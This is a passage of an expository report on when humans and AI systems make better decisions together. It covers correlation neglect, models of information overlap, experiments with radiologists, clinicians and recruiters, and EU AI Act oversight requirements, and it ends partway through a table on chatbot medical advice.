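Even correct advice can mislead an operator through correlation neglect, which means treating two judgements as independent evidence when they rest partly on the same information. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease and then tests positive. A positive result is three times as common among people with the disease as among people without it (a likelihood ratio of 3), so the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1 and the doctor should be 75% confident that the patient has the disease. A machine given the same result also arrives at 75%. If the doctor treats the machine's estimate as new evidence and multiplies the odds by 3 again, they become 9:1 and the doctor's confidence rises to 90%, even though the estimate added no information about the patient.

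Neglecting correlation is different from automation bias, because an operator can be sceptical of the machine and still make this mistake. If the doctor gives the machine's judgement half weight, by taking the square root of its likelihood ratio, the odds are 5.2:1 and the confidence is 84%, even though the judgement should have had no weight.

The doctor reaches the same diagnosis at 84% or 90% as at 75%. But double counting can reverse a diagnosis when other evidence contradicts the first test. Suppose a second, independent test comes back negative and divides the odds by 5. The correct odds are then 3:5, or a 38% chance of disease. A doctor who has counted the first test twice gets 9:5, or 64%.

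### Repeated numbers in the laboratory

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid people to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased estimate. One group of 47 participants saw all four estimates. Another 47 saw A's estimate and its average with each of the other three. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows A's estimate can work out the others from the averages.

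In one round the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best estimate was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, so the naive answer was their average, 9.88. The true number was 10, so the naive answer happened to be closer. Over many rounds it does worse, because it gives A's estimate a weight of 62.5% and each of the others 12.5%, which makes the mean squared error 75% higher than with equal weights.

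Enke and Zimmermann scored people on a scale from 0, for the best estimate, to 1, for averaging the messages as they stand. The median score was 0.68 in the group with repeated information and 0.05 in the other. Most people either corrected for the repetition or ignored it almost completely, with few in between. Those with better cognitive skills were more likely to correct for it. Higher stakes hardly helped. The median was still 0.65 when average earnings in the group with repeated information were nearly twice as high.

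The neglect essentially disappeared when participants had only two messages to combine. It also became rare when the same people worked on both versions of the task, which drew their attention to the repetition. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that most people can do the arithmetic but don't notice that they need to.

An operator with one machine also has only two judgements to combine, which is encouraging. But the participants knew exactly which estimates went into each message. A doctor rarely knows which features of an X-ray led to a machine's prediction, so they usually cannot discount the features they have already considered.

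### What the machine adds and what misuse costs

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out mathematically when double counting outweighs the benefit of a machine's advice. They begin with the value of information. Someone who knows nothing about a particular case has some expected loss, and the value *v*(*S*) of a signal *S* is the most that anyone could reduce this loss by using it. If the operator already has information *H*, the marginal value of the machine's signal *A* is

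$$v(A\mid H) = v(A,H) - v(H).$$

The marginal value of a machine's signal can differ greatly from its value alone. In one of their examples, a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a doctor and a machine each flag 70% of the ill and 1% of the healthy. One flag alone implies a 6.5% chance of illness, which may be too low to justify treatment, so either signal has little value by itself. If their judgements are independent, two flags raise the chance to 83%, and the machine's marginal value is large. But if both always flag the same patients, perhaps because they react to the same shadow on an X-ray, the second flag adds nothing and the chance remains 6.5%. A doctor who neglects the correlation believes it is 83%.

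The operator's actual gain from seeing the machine's output is its marginal value minus a penalty for misuse:

$$L_{\text{person}} - L_{\text{pair}} = v(A\mid H) - \text{misuse penalty}.$$

When loss is squared error, the penalty is the average squared distance between the operator's estimate and the best possible estimate from the same two signals. Amin and colleagues prove this for squared error and some related measures, but not for a simple count of wrong answers. An operator who combined the signals perfectly would have no penalty and could never do worse by seeing the machine's output.

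To measure how much the partners' information overlaps, the model supposes that the world contains many small, independent cues about the quantity in question. The operator averages one set of cues and the machine another. The overlap coefficient λ is the share of the machine's cues that the operator already has:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{cues that both have}}{\text{all the machine's cues}}.$$

It measures shared information, whereas error overlap measures shared failures.

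Let $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ be the precision of the operator's and the machine's signals, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. Let $\tau_0$ be the precision of what people know before they look at the case. An operator who neglects correlation weights each source by its precision, which would be correct if the sources were independent. If *T* stands for the sum of all three precisions, the pair's mean squared error is

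$$L_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{T}\left(1+\frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T}\right).$$

The operator doesn't anticipate the overlap, so they expect an error of only 1/*T*. The overlap makes the real error larger by the factor in brackets.

### Three regimes

The person alone has an error of $1/(\tau_0+\tau_H)$, so seeing the machine's output reduces the operator's error when

$$\tau_A > (\tau_0+\tau_H)(2\lambda-1).$$

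If λ is below one half, the right-hand side is negative, so any machine helps, however weak. If λ is above one half, a machine makes the operator worse unless its precision exceeds this threshold.

The machine alone has an error of $1/(\tau_0+\tau_A)$. With *k* as shorthand for $\tau_H/(2\lambda)$, it outperforms the pair when $\tau_A$ exceeds

$$\tau_{\text{auto}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(k-\tau_0+\sqrt{(k-\tau_0)^2+4k(\tau_0+\tau_H)}\right).$$

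Synergy is possible only between the two thresholds, and that range exists only if

$$\lambda < \bar\lambda = \frac12+\frac{\tau_H}{2(\tau_0+\tau_H)}.$$

The table applies these formulas to three illustrative levels of overlap from Amin and colleagues, with $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ both set to 1. A machine with a precision of 1 is then as good as the operator.

| Overlap λ | Person alone is best | Pair is best | Machine alone is best |
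|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (low) | Never | $\tau_A$ below 1.55 | $\tau_A$ above 1.55 |
| 0.67 (intermediate) | $\tau_A$ below 0.68 | $\tau_A$ from 0.68 to 1.10 | $\tau_A$ above 1.10 |
| 0.85 (high) | $\tau_A$ below 1 | Never | $\tau_A$ above 1 |

When the overlap λ is above 0.75, synergy is not possible here and the better partner should always decide alone. This limit falls to 0.60 for a less informed operator with $\tau_H = 0.25$, so a weak operator who neglects correlation needs a machine with more information of its own.

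Double counting does fairly little harm in this model. With these settings, a machine raises the operator's mean squared error by at most 2% at an overlap of 0.67, 7% at 0.85 and 12.5% at complete overlap. The overconfidence is much larger. If the machine repeats the operator's estimate, the operator expects a mean squared error of 0.33, but the actual value is 0.56.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

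In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested whether professionals make this mistake. They had 227 radiologists examine chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients and state the probability of various abnormalities. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as symptoms and laboratory results. The system, an academic program from 2019 called CheXpert, used only the X-ray. Some radiologists judged the same patients both with and without its predictions. The researchers used the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

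On the two main kinds of abnormality, CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC, here the probability of ranking a random abnormal case above a random normal one, was 0.85. A formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' unaided judgements reached 0.88. Seeing the predictions narrowed the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and CheXpert's by 18%, so the radiologists did pay attention to them. But the predictions didn't reduce the radiologists' average error, the distance between the stated probability and the right answer of 0 or 1. The error was 0.226 without predictions or clinical history, and the predictions changed it by a statistically insignificant +0.003. Clinical history, which CheXpert didn't have, reduced the error by 4%.

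Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. CheXpert's predictions improved accuracy when they gave an abnormality a very low probability, and reduced it when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own, but made those who had been confident, and usually right, that no abnormality was present less accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how the radiologists combined their own reading with CheXpert's prediction. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists treated the prediction as independent of their reading but gave it only 0.26 of the weight appropriate for independent evidence. They gave their own judgement a weight of 0.88. Underweighting the AI in this way is close to the opposite of automation bias. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found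 that people gave the AI too little weight.

With weights this low, simple repetition does little damage. The doctor in the first example would end up at 78% instead of 90%. Ignoring overlap can also move a judgement in the wrong direction, which is a larger problem. About 15% of the cases were positive for these abnormalities, so a prediction of 30% looks like evidence of disease. If a radiologist has noticed a faint shadow and put the probability at 50%, treating the 30% as independent evidence and using the estimated weights would raise the radiologist's estimate to 56%. But if CheXpert's figure reflects the same shadow, it may be a reason to lower the estimate, because the program rated the shadow as less suspicious than the radiologist did.

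The researchers sorted the radiologists' assessments by how CheXpert's evidence would look to someone who ignored the overlap.

| How the evidence would look | Share of assessments | Change in error with AI | Change if the radiologist had combined the evidence perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no stronger than it really was | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, but too strong | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
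| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The predictions did the most harm where correlation neglect would lead radiologists to adjust their probabilities in the wrong direction. Merely giving CheXpert too little weight could not produce these losses, since a radiologist who adjusts too little in the right direction still improves. Agarwal and colleagues also rejected the idea that fear of liability makes radiologists raise their probabilities but never lower them, because the radiologists did lower them when CheXpert predicted with high confidence that nothing was there. However, the researchers had not preregistered this modelling.

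How the radiologists compare with CheXpert depends partly on who defines the right answer. When the standard was the average judgement of the other participants instead of that of the five specialists, CheXpert outperformed only 43% to 48% of the radiologists, and seeing its predictions made them slightly worse on average. Neither standard is a confirmed diagnosis, which doesn't exist for many of these conditions. The finding that uncertain predictions do harm held under both standards.

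### Testing the model's assumptions

Amin and colleagues expect λ to stay stable as machines improve, because they assume that a better machine draws more cues at random from a fixed pool and so picks up familiar and unfamiliar information in constant proportions. They acknowledge that a new sensor would change the pool. Developers can also choose cues deliberately, and Amin and colleagues recommend training machines to predict what people miss, which would lower λ.

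They also conclude that if operators keep neglecting correlation, a sufficiently capable machine will eventually do better alone. This holds only if the machine can obtain most of what the operator knows. The formula for the pair's error is symmetric in the two partners, so the rule about one half also applies with their roles swapped, and adding the operator to the machine always helps if the machine has no more than half of the operator's cues. Adding the judgment of a mushroom picker who relies mainly on smell, texture and habitat would therefore improve on any app that uses only a photograph, even if the picker counts some evidence twice.

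Operators in the model never learn, but real operators change how they use a machine. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned when the AI was reliable, or they may simply have become more willing to accept its findings. If they gave its output more weight without allowing for its overlap with their own evidence, their double counting would have worsened.

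The cut-off at λ = ½ assumes that the operator gives the machine's signal the full weight that independent evidence would deserve. If the operator gives it only a share *b* of that weight, the same algebra moves the cut-off to 1 − *b*/2. At *b* = 0.26, the figure for the radiologists, even a weak machine would help at any overlap below 87%. This comparison is rough because the two papers model different kinds of judgement. Still, the radiologists gained nothing on average, so either their overlap with CheXpert was very high or the model describes diagnosis poorly.

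Another simplification is that the machine provides only a single number. Suppose $\tau_0$, $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ are all 1 and the overlap is one half. The operator's mean squared error is 0.50 without the machine and 0.444 with it under correlation neglect. Perfect use of the machine's number would give 0.429. If the machine also listed its cues, so that the operator could add only the new ones, the error could fall to 0.40. An explanation that identifies the evidence behind a prediction could therefore help even an operator who already combines signals perfectly, provided that the explanation is accurate.

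The model's least realistic assumption about weak operators is that they use their own information perfectly. It treats low competence only as having too few cues, but real operators also misread the cues they have. If a machine is given the same X-ray as a poor reader, their overlap is close to 1 and the model predicts that the machine can't help. In practice, it could still help by interpreting the image better.

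### Withholding the machine's output

If an institution can identify the cases in which a machine's output makes the operator worse, it can hide the output in those cases. In the model of Amin and colleagues, the institution should hide the output for the whole task when overlap is above one half and the machine is below the first threshold. Agarwal and colleagues looked for a finer rule that would use CheXpert's prediction to assign each case to CheXpert alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the prediction.

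They calculated the best rule for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. They assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per patient and estimated from the radiologists' decisions that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed finding. If a missed finding costs less than about $100, the best rule leaves almost every case to CheXpert. As the cost rises, radiologists handle up to 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the prediction. There would be no need to hide predictions from radiologists who combined the evidence perfectly. Compared with leaving every case to an unaided radiologist, the rule that minimises errors also saves $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time.

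The researchers derived this rule from the experimental data and did not test it on radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists may approach cases differently if they learn that CheXpert's output is hidden only when its prediction is uncertain. The rule works because the radiologists did better than CheXpert on those uncertain cases. A weak operator may not, and hiding the output would then leave the case to someone no better than the program.

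A hospital could instead collect the radiologist's judgement first and combine it with the prediction using a formula, as the researchers did to reach an AUC of 0.88. The formula can allow for overlap between the two, but it needs past cases with known answers, and radiologists might exaggerate their judgements to influence the result. Amin and colleagues suggest training operators or designing interfaces that separate new information from what the operator already has. For example, a mushroom app could state that it judged only the colour and shape of the cap in the photograph. The picker would then know that the app's verdict adds nothing new about the cap's appearance, and that the smell and the base of the stem are still separate evidence.

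## How the skill of operator and machine changes the result

In practice, operators receive a mix of right and wrong advice, and an institution needs to know the net effect. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 such effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the machine alone and the two together.

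To compare studies with different measures, Vaccaro and colleagues express each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
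| Pair against the better partner, where that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Pair against the better partner, where that was the machine | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, a person working with a machine did better than the person alone (augmentation) but not better than both the person alone and the machine alone (synergy). When people were better than the machine, adding the machine usually improved their results, but when the machine was better, adding a person usually made its results worse.

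About 85% of the effects came from tasks where people chose between fixed options, and in those tasks the average loss against the better partner was 0.27. Tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, but with only 34 effects the gain was not statistically significant.

### Why it matters which partner is stronger

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the reversal with an experiment that used the same interface and participant pool for different tasks. The machine's accuracy was 73% on both tasks below.

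| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

One hypothesis is that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the machine, which resembles the "dual burden" that Kruger and Dunning described. A rough calculation supports this hypothesis. If errors were independent and each task had two possible answers, people correctly settled about 60% of their disagreements with the machine in the review task and 86% in the bird task.

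But part of the reversal would occur even if both groups were equally good at choosing. In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the person made the final decision, so their own answer was the default. Suppose operators switch to the machine's answer in 60% of disagreements where it is right and 20% where it is wrong. With the other assumptions unchanged, they would score about 72% on the reviews, just below the machine, and 85% on the birds, well above their score alone. Being slow to switch does little harm to strong operators because they keep fewer wrong answers than weak ones do.

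The two tasks also differ in other ways, including how easily a person can check the machine's answer. Someone who sees the machine's label for a bird can look at the picture again and check the beak, but a fake review may contain nothing that shows it is fake.

Vaccaro and colleagues judged each partner's skill only relative to the other's. A person who is right 60% of the time counts as the stronger partner if the machine is right 55% of the time, so the gain of 0.46 is not evidence about experts in particular. Results also varied widely between experiments, and most of that variation remains unexplained. The method may slightly exaggerate the average loss, because a partner who was lucky in the test is more likely to count as the better one. This bias cannot explain the gains where people were stronger, since it would make those gains look smaller.

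Newer reviews have not settled whether the reversal holds for later systems. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) revisits the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues used and argues that researchers should test how people learn to work with a machine. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled studies of explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons for their output. People performed better with this support than without it, but the explanations added little beyond the recommendations themselves, and studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains. These comparisons concern augmentation and do not show whether there was synergy.

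### Novices, middling operators and experts

*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared operators of different skill while keeping the machine's accuracy constant. The participants were 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help with Alzheimer's research by judging whether the blood in a mouse's brain vessel is flowing or has stalled. They judged 40 videos alone, practised with a simulated assistant that was right 75% of the time, and then judged another 40 videos with its recommendations. The study grouped the players by how accurate they were when working alone.

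| Players | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the assistant | Right recommendations rejected | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest 16 | 51% | 67% | 23% | 36% |
| Middle 33 | 68% | 74% | 23% | 60% |
| Best 9 | 88% | 88% | 9% | 80% |

The weakest players were no better than chance on their own. The assistant helped them a great deal, but they still scored below the 75% they would have reached by accepting every recommendation. The middle group did better than the weakest because it rejected more of the wrong recommendations, while both groups rejected correct ones equally often.

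On yes/no questions, an operator improves on a machine with accuracy $a_M$ only if

$$\frac{P(\text{reject}\mid\text{machine wrong})}{P(\text{reject}\mid\text{machine right})} > \frac{a_M}{1-a_M}.$$

To beat a machine that is right 75% of the time, an operator must be more than 3 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. The weakest players were 1.6 times as likely, the middle group 2.6 times and the best players 8.6 times. Only the best players therefore beat the assistant, and on average they did no better than when they worked alone.

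The researchers grouped players by a single test, so some of the weakest may just have had a bad round. Their score of 53% in an earlier practice round without the assistant suggests that this matters little. The best players scored only 83% in that practice round, so the 88% they later scored alone may have been partly luck, and the assistant may have helped them slightly after all.

Inkpen and colleagues found the most mixed results in the middle group, whose skill was closest to the assistant's. Of these 33 players, 20 improved and 11 got worse. Much of this variation could be noise, because each test had only 40 videos. Even if every player had really improved by six percentage points, about eight would appear to get worse. Six players, all from this group, said they had ignored the assistant, and four of them scored lower in the second test. If they did ignore it, its recommendations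 cannot have caused the drop.

### Tuning a machine to its user's weak side

The assistant came in three versions, each right on 75% of the videos but with different errors. Each player worked with one version.

| Version of the assistant | Right on flowing vessels | Right on stalled vessels | Middle group, alone | Middle group, with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75% | 75% | 66% | 70% |
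| Few false alarms | 95% | 55% | 68% | 72% |
| Few missed stalls | 55% | 95% | 70% | 80% |

Working alone, players recognised 75% of the flowing vessels but only 57% of the stalled ones. The version that rarely missed a stall was therefore accurate on the vessels that players most often misjudged. Most of its mistakes were false alarms about flowing vessels, which players could often recognise as flowing. Across all skill levels, players rejected 68% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 48% for the version that rarely gave a false alarm.

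The players benefited from the assistant without understanding its weaknesses. Most thought it made as many errors on one kind of vessel as on the other, whichever version they had used. This is encouraging for weak operators, who may be unable to learn where a machine fails. A designer who knows the mistakes these operators typically make can choose machine errors that they are likely to catch.

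The evidence for this tuning is weak, though. Only eight players in the middle group used the most helpful version, and the choice of version made no significant difference across all 58 players.

The three versions are also equally accurate only when half of the vessels have stalled. In the ordinary game, players see four flowing vessels for every stalled one. There, the version that rarely misses a stall would be right 63% of the time on its own, and the version that rarely gives a false alarm 87%. If players responded as they did in the experiment, they would be right about 79% of the time with either version. They would find 72% of the stalls with the first version and 60% with the second, so the better choice depends on how much a missed stall matters.

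### Help for weaker readers, harm for the best

In the vessel task, the best operators had little to gain from the machine but lost nothing by using it. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) found signs that a machine can also make strong operators perform worse. It reanalysed a British study in which 50 professionals read the mammograms of 180 women, 60 of whom had cancer, once with a detection program's marks and once without. The original researchers had found no significant effect on average.

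Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that gains and losses were cancelling out. They scored each reader by the share of cancers called back for further tests minus the share of healthy women called back. They divided the cancers into 45 easier ones and 15 that at least half the readers had missed without the program. The table shows how many of the cancers the readers and the program each found alone.

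| | Easier cancers | Harder cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 44 weaker readers | 90% | 29% |
| 6 best readers | 92% | 40% |
| Detection program | 82% | 27% |

With the program, the 44 weaker readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, or less than one extra cancer per reader. The six best readers found 14.5 points fewer of the harder cancers, or about two of the 15. Their detection rate fell to roughly 26%, close to the program's own rate and below what the weaker readers achieved without help.

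One plausible reason is that the best readers could find some hard cancers that the program left unmarked. A missing mark can only make a reader miss a cancer that the reader would otherwise have found, so missing marks could lead the best readers to miss more cancers. In the vessel experiment, by contrast, the researchers chose where the assistant would be wrong, so its errors did not necessarily fall on the hardest videos.

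The harm to the best readers is much less certain than it appears from the numbers. Povyakalo and colleagues drew the lines between the groups after seeing the data, and the confidence intervals don't account for that. The loss was estimated from about 90 pairs of readings by six people. Some of them may have ranked among the best partly through luck when reading without the program, in which case their scores would have fallen the second time anyway. The researchers reply that readers' overall scores were not significantly correlated with the share of cancers they found, but the correlation was close to significance. The result also conflicts with the radiology experiments in which experience reduced the harm from wrong advice.

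On the harder cancers, the 44 weaker readers found 29% and the program found 27%. Povyakalo and colleagues don't report how much the program changed those readers' results, which would be the most relevant comparison for two weak partners.

### Doctors who followed good advice too seldom

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, tested 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students on ear infections. Participants chose between three diagnoses for each of 21 photographs of children's eardrums. They then saw the photographs again in a different order, with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made these up to favour the right diagnosis on 18 photographs (86%).

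Average accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. Doctors with at least 11 years of experience went from 69% to 80%, and those with five years or less from 61% to 73%. Every group improved, and every group remained below the system. (The study's own count of individual decisions gives a final accuracy of about 70% rather than 75%, a discrepancy that doesn't affect this ranking.)

Most of the gap came from participants not using good advice. They misdiagnosed 17% of the photographs that the system got right, which lowered their accuracy by nearly 15 percentage points compared with always following it. They correctly diagnosed 25% of the photographs that it got wrong, which raised their accuracy by less than four points.

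When people rely too little on a machine that is more accurate than they are, exaggerating its confidence can improve their decisions. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) describes an experiment with two-option questions about paintings, sarcasm, landmarks and census data. For about half of the participants, the researchers overstated the machine's certainty, for instance showing 70% as 80%. These participants were 2 to 6 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the true figures. The exaggeration helped only because the machine was better than its users. With a machine weaker than its users, it would be more likely to replace right answers with wrong ones.

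Advice from a more accurate machine doesn't always make the operator more accurate. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians and trainees four real case histories each and asked whether they would refer the child for an autism evaluation. For two of the cases, a program underlined relevant behaviour in the text and suggested a diagnosis. Participants were right in 57% of decisions with the program and 67% without it, although the program's suggestions were right in 76% of the decisions where participants saw them (32 of 42).

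With so few decisions, the true effect could range from a loss of about 30 percentage points to a gain of about 10. Trainees scored 55% overall with the program and 65% without it, so the experiment provides no evidence that it helped them overall. Leroy and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such support can help inexperienced clinicians, because trainees were right 69% of the time when the program was. Fully trained clinicians made a different mistake from the trainees, failing to accept many of the program's correct suggestions. They were right in only nine of the 16 decisions where the program was right.

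### A less accurate machine that keeps people attentive

So far, we have assumed that the operator's skill is fixed. But people can choose how hard to work, and a more accurate machine gives them less reason to make an effort. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that a less accurate machine can therefore lead to better decisions.

In his model, a recruiter gains 1 for a right decision and loses *C* in effort by examining an application carefully. Careful examination always reveals the right answer, so it is worth 1 − *C*. Following the machine is worth the probability that it is right. If *C* is 0.2, careful examination is worth 0.8. With a machine that is right 75% of the time on every application, the recruiter therefore examines everything and makes no mistakes. With one that is right 85% of the time, the recruiter examines nothing, and accuracy falls to 85%. The recruiter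 is better off because of the saved effort, but the employer gets worse decisions.

The argument holds only if the operator can find the right answer by trying harder. If careful examination were right only 72% of the time, the operator would do better following either machine than examining the application alone, and the more accurate machine would lead to better decisions. Attention still helps a weak operator who can add something to the machine's advice, but much less than in the model.

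Dell'Acqua ran an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and judged whether the candidate's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to a perfect system, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75%, or no system. Those with a system knew how accurate it was and practised with it first.

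Recruiters whose system was 75% accurate spent more time on each application than those whose system was 85% accurate. They also accepted their system's recommendations less often and made slightly better decisions. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of this advantage. On average, recruiters made better decisions with either system than with none.

The difference in decisions between the two groups is small, although the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking". It was not statistically significant when decisions were scored as right or wrong, only on a ten-point scale that also counted how confident the recruiters were. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, estimates from the paper's regression results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time with no system, 75.4% with the weaker one and 74.4% with the better one.

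If these estimates are right, the employer would have done best to use the 85% system without recruiters. Recruiters who worked with it lowered its accuracy by more than ten points, so on this measure their main problem was overruling it too often, not following it blindly. Recruiters with the 75% system were only as accurate as the system itself. Collins points out that the two groups read different descriptions, with one system said to have performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other to have performed "well" and made "some". This wording may have affected recruiters as much as the percentages did, and Collins doubts that a new experiment would reproduce the difference in accuracy.

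The findings on time and effort are more convincing. They suggest that a better system can make recruiters less attentive, which matters to an employer who needs their attention. The findings don't justify buying a worse system, especially for operators whose extra attention adds little.

### Which combinations researchers have tested

The table below compares each pair with its better member. The recruiter figures are Collins's estimates. The radiographer figures are a rough calculation from Rainey and colleagues' experiment, assuming that participants saw each X-ray examination equally often.

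| Operators and task | Person alone | Machine alone | Pair | Pair minus better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points |
| Blood vessels, weakest players | 51% | 75% | 67% | −8 |
| Blood vessels, middle players | 68% | 75% | 74% | −1 |
| Eardrum photographs | 64% | 86% | 75% | −11 |
| Autism referrals | 67% | 76% | 57% | −19 |
| Recruiters, weaker system | 72% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
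| Recruiters, better system | 72% | 85% | 74% | −11 |
| Student radiographers | 50% | 57% | 54% | −3 |
| Qualified radiographers | 58% | 57% | 65% | +7 |
| Blood vessels, best players | 88% | 75% | 88% | 0 |
| Images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 |

If a partner counts as weak when it is right less than 70% of the time, most of the experiments in the table pair a weak operator with a stronger machine. That threshold is arbitrary, and it is far too lenient for many medical tasks. In these experiments, the operator usually improves but the pair does worse than the machine alone. The autism study, which is also the smallest, is the exception.

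There is less evidence on strong operators. Results from the bird images and the nine best vessel players suggest that strong operators can keep or improve their accuracy when working with a machine that is somewhat less accurate than they are. But both machines were right about three quarters of the time, so neither experiment shows how a very inaccurate machine would affect a good operator. The best evidence on pairing a strong operator with a strong machine comes from the Swedish screening trial, where AI support increased the number of cancers found.

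The evidence is thinnest for pairs in which both partners are weak. The radiographers and their system come closest to an ordinary working pair. The qualified radiographers were slightly better than the system and improved with its help, while the students were slightly worse and remained so after using it. The reversal that Vaccaro and colleagues found may therefore also hold for two weak partners. But participants saw additional views of the limb before their final answer, which could account for some of the improvement.

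Other experiments with two weak partners had conflicting results. In the moving-dots experiment by Li and Steyvers, people working with a weak machine did much better than either partner alone when the machine's confidence reliably showed which of its answers were right. In the breast-screening experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, readers found fewer cancers with the program's marks than without them.

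One likely reason for the difference is that the breast-screening readers and the program tended to miss the same cancers. Knowing that both partners have low accuracy is therefore not enough to predict whether pairing them will help. No experiment here varied the skill of both partners while keeping the overlap in their errors fixed.

### The legal requirement of a competent overseer

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on human oversight to limit the harm from systems it classes as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants. Article 14 will require developers to build these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override their output. Article 26 will require organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

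Neither article specifies how accurate an overseer must be. The experiments suggest that an overseer needs more than the ability to do the task well alone, which is how an organisation might interpret "competence". The most experienced doctors in the eardrum study had the best results at a task from their own profession, but they still lowered the system's accuracy.

An overseer needs more skill as the machine gets more accurate. If a system is right 75% of the time, an overseer improves accuracy on yes/no decisions only if they are more than three times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one. If the system is right 95% of the time, they must be more than 19 times as likely. An overseer who improved the accuracy of an older system may therefore reduce the accuracy of its replacement, even if they are as skilled as before.

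An organisation could measure how often prospective overseers reject right outputs and how often they reject wrong ones by having them work with both good and bad output, as in the test that Morey, Rayo and Woods propose. Qualifications and years of service don't provide these rates.

Article 14 aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, not just accuracy, so stopping a few disastrous decisions may be worth some additional minor mistakes. If accepting a wrong output does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the overseer of the 95% accurate system needs to be only 1.9 times as likely to reject wrong outputs as right ones. The weakest vessel players, at 1.6 times, would still fall short, but the middle group would meet that standard.

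## Unskilled users working with chatbots

A chatbot's answer depends on what the user thinks to type, whereas a detection program marks a scan whether or not the reader knows what to look for. A mushroom picker who asks about "a white mushroom with a ring on the stem" may never mention the base of the stem, where the clearest sign of a death cap is found.

Working with a chatbot involves four stages: the operator asks a question and supplies the relevant facts, the chatbot answers, the operator judges whether the answer is right and which parts apply, and the operator acts on it. An operator who knows little about the subject can make mistakes at any of their three stages, and a poor question can also make the chatbot's answer worse. Errors can compound from one stage to the next.

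Testing a chatbot alone measures only its answers, usually to questions that experts wrote. Some tasks, such as growing cells or running a shop, can't be tested this way because a chatbot can't do them alone. Experiments on those tasks can show augmentation, meaning that people do better with the chatbot than without it, but not synergy, which requires the person and chatbot together to outperform either one alone.

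### Medical questions from the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about an illness. The 1,298 participants, all adults in Britain, read scenarios such as that of a 20-year-old student with a sudden, very severe headache. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

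When given the full scenarios directly, the models chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases and named at least one relevant condition in 94.9%. Participants who used the same models chose the right course in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group, and named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of a little under half.

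The conversations show where the relevant conditions were lost.

| Where a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
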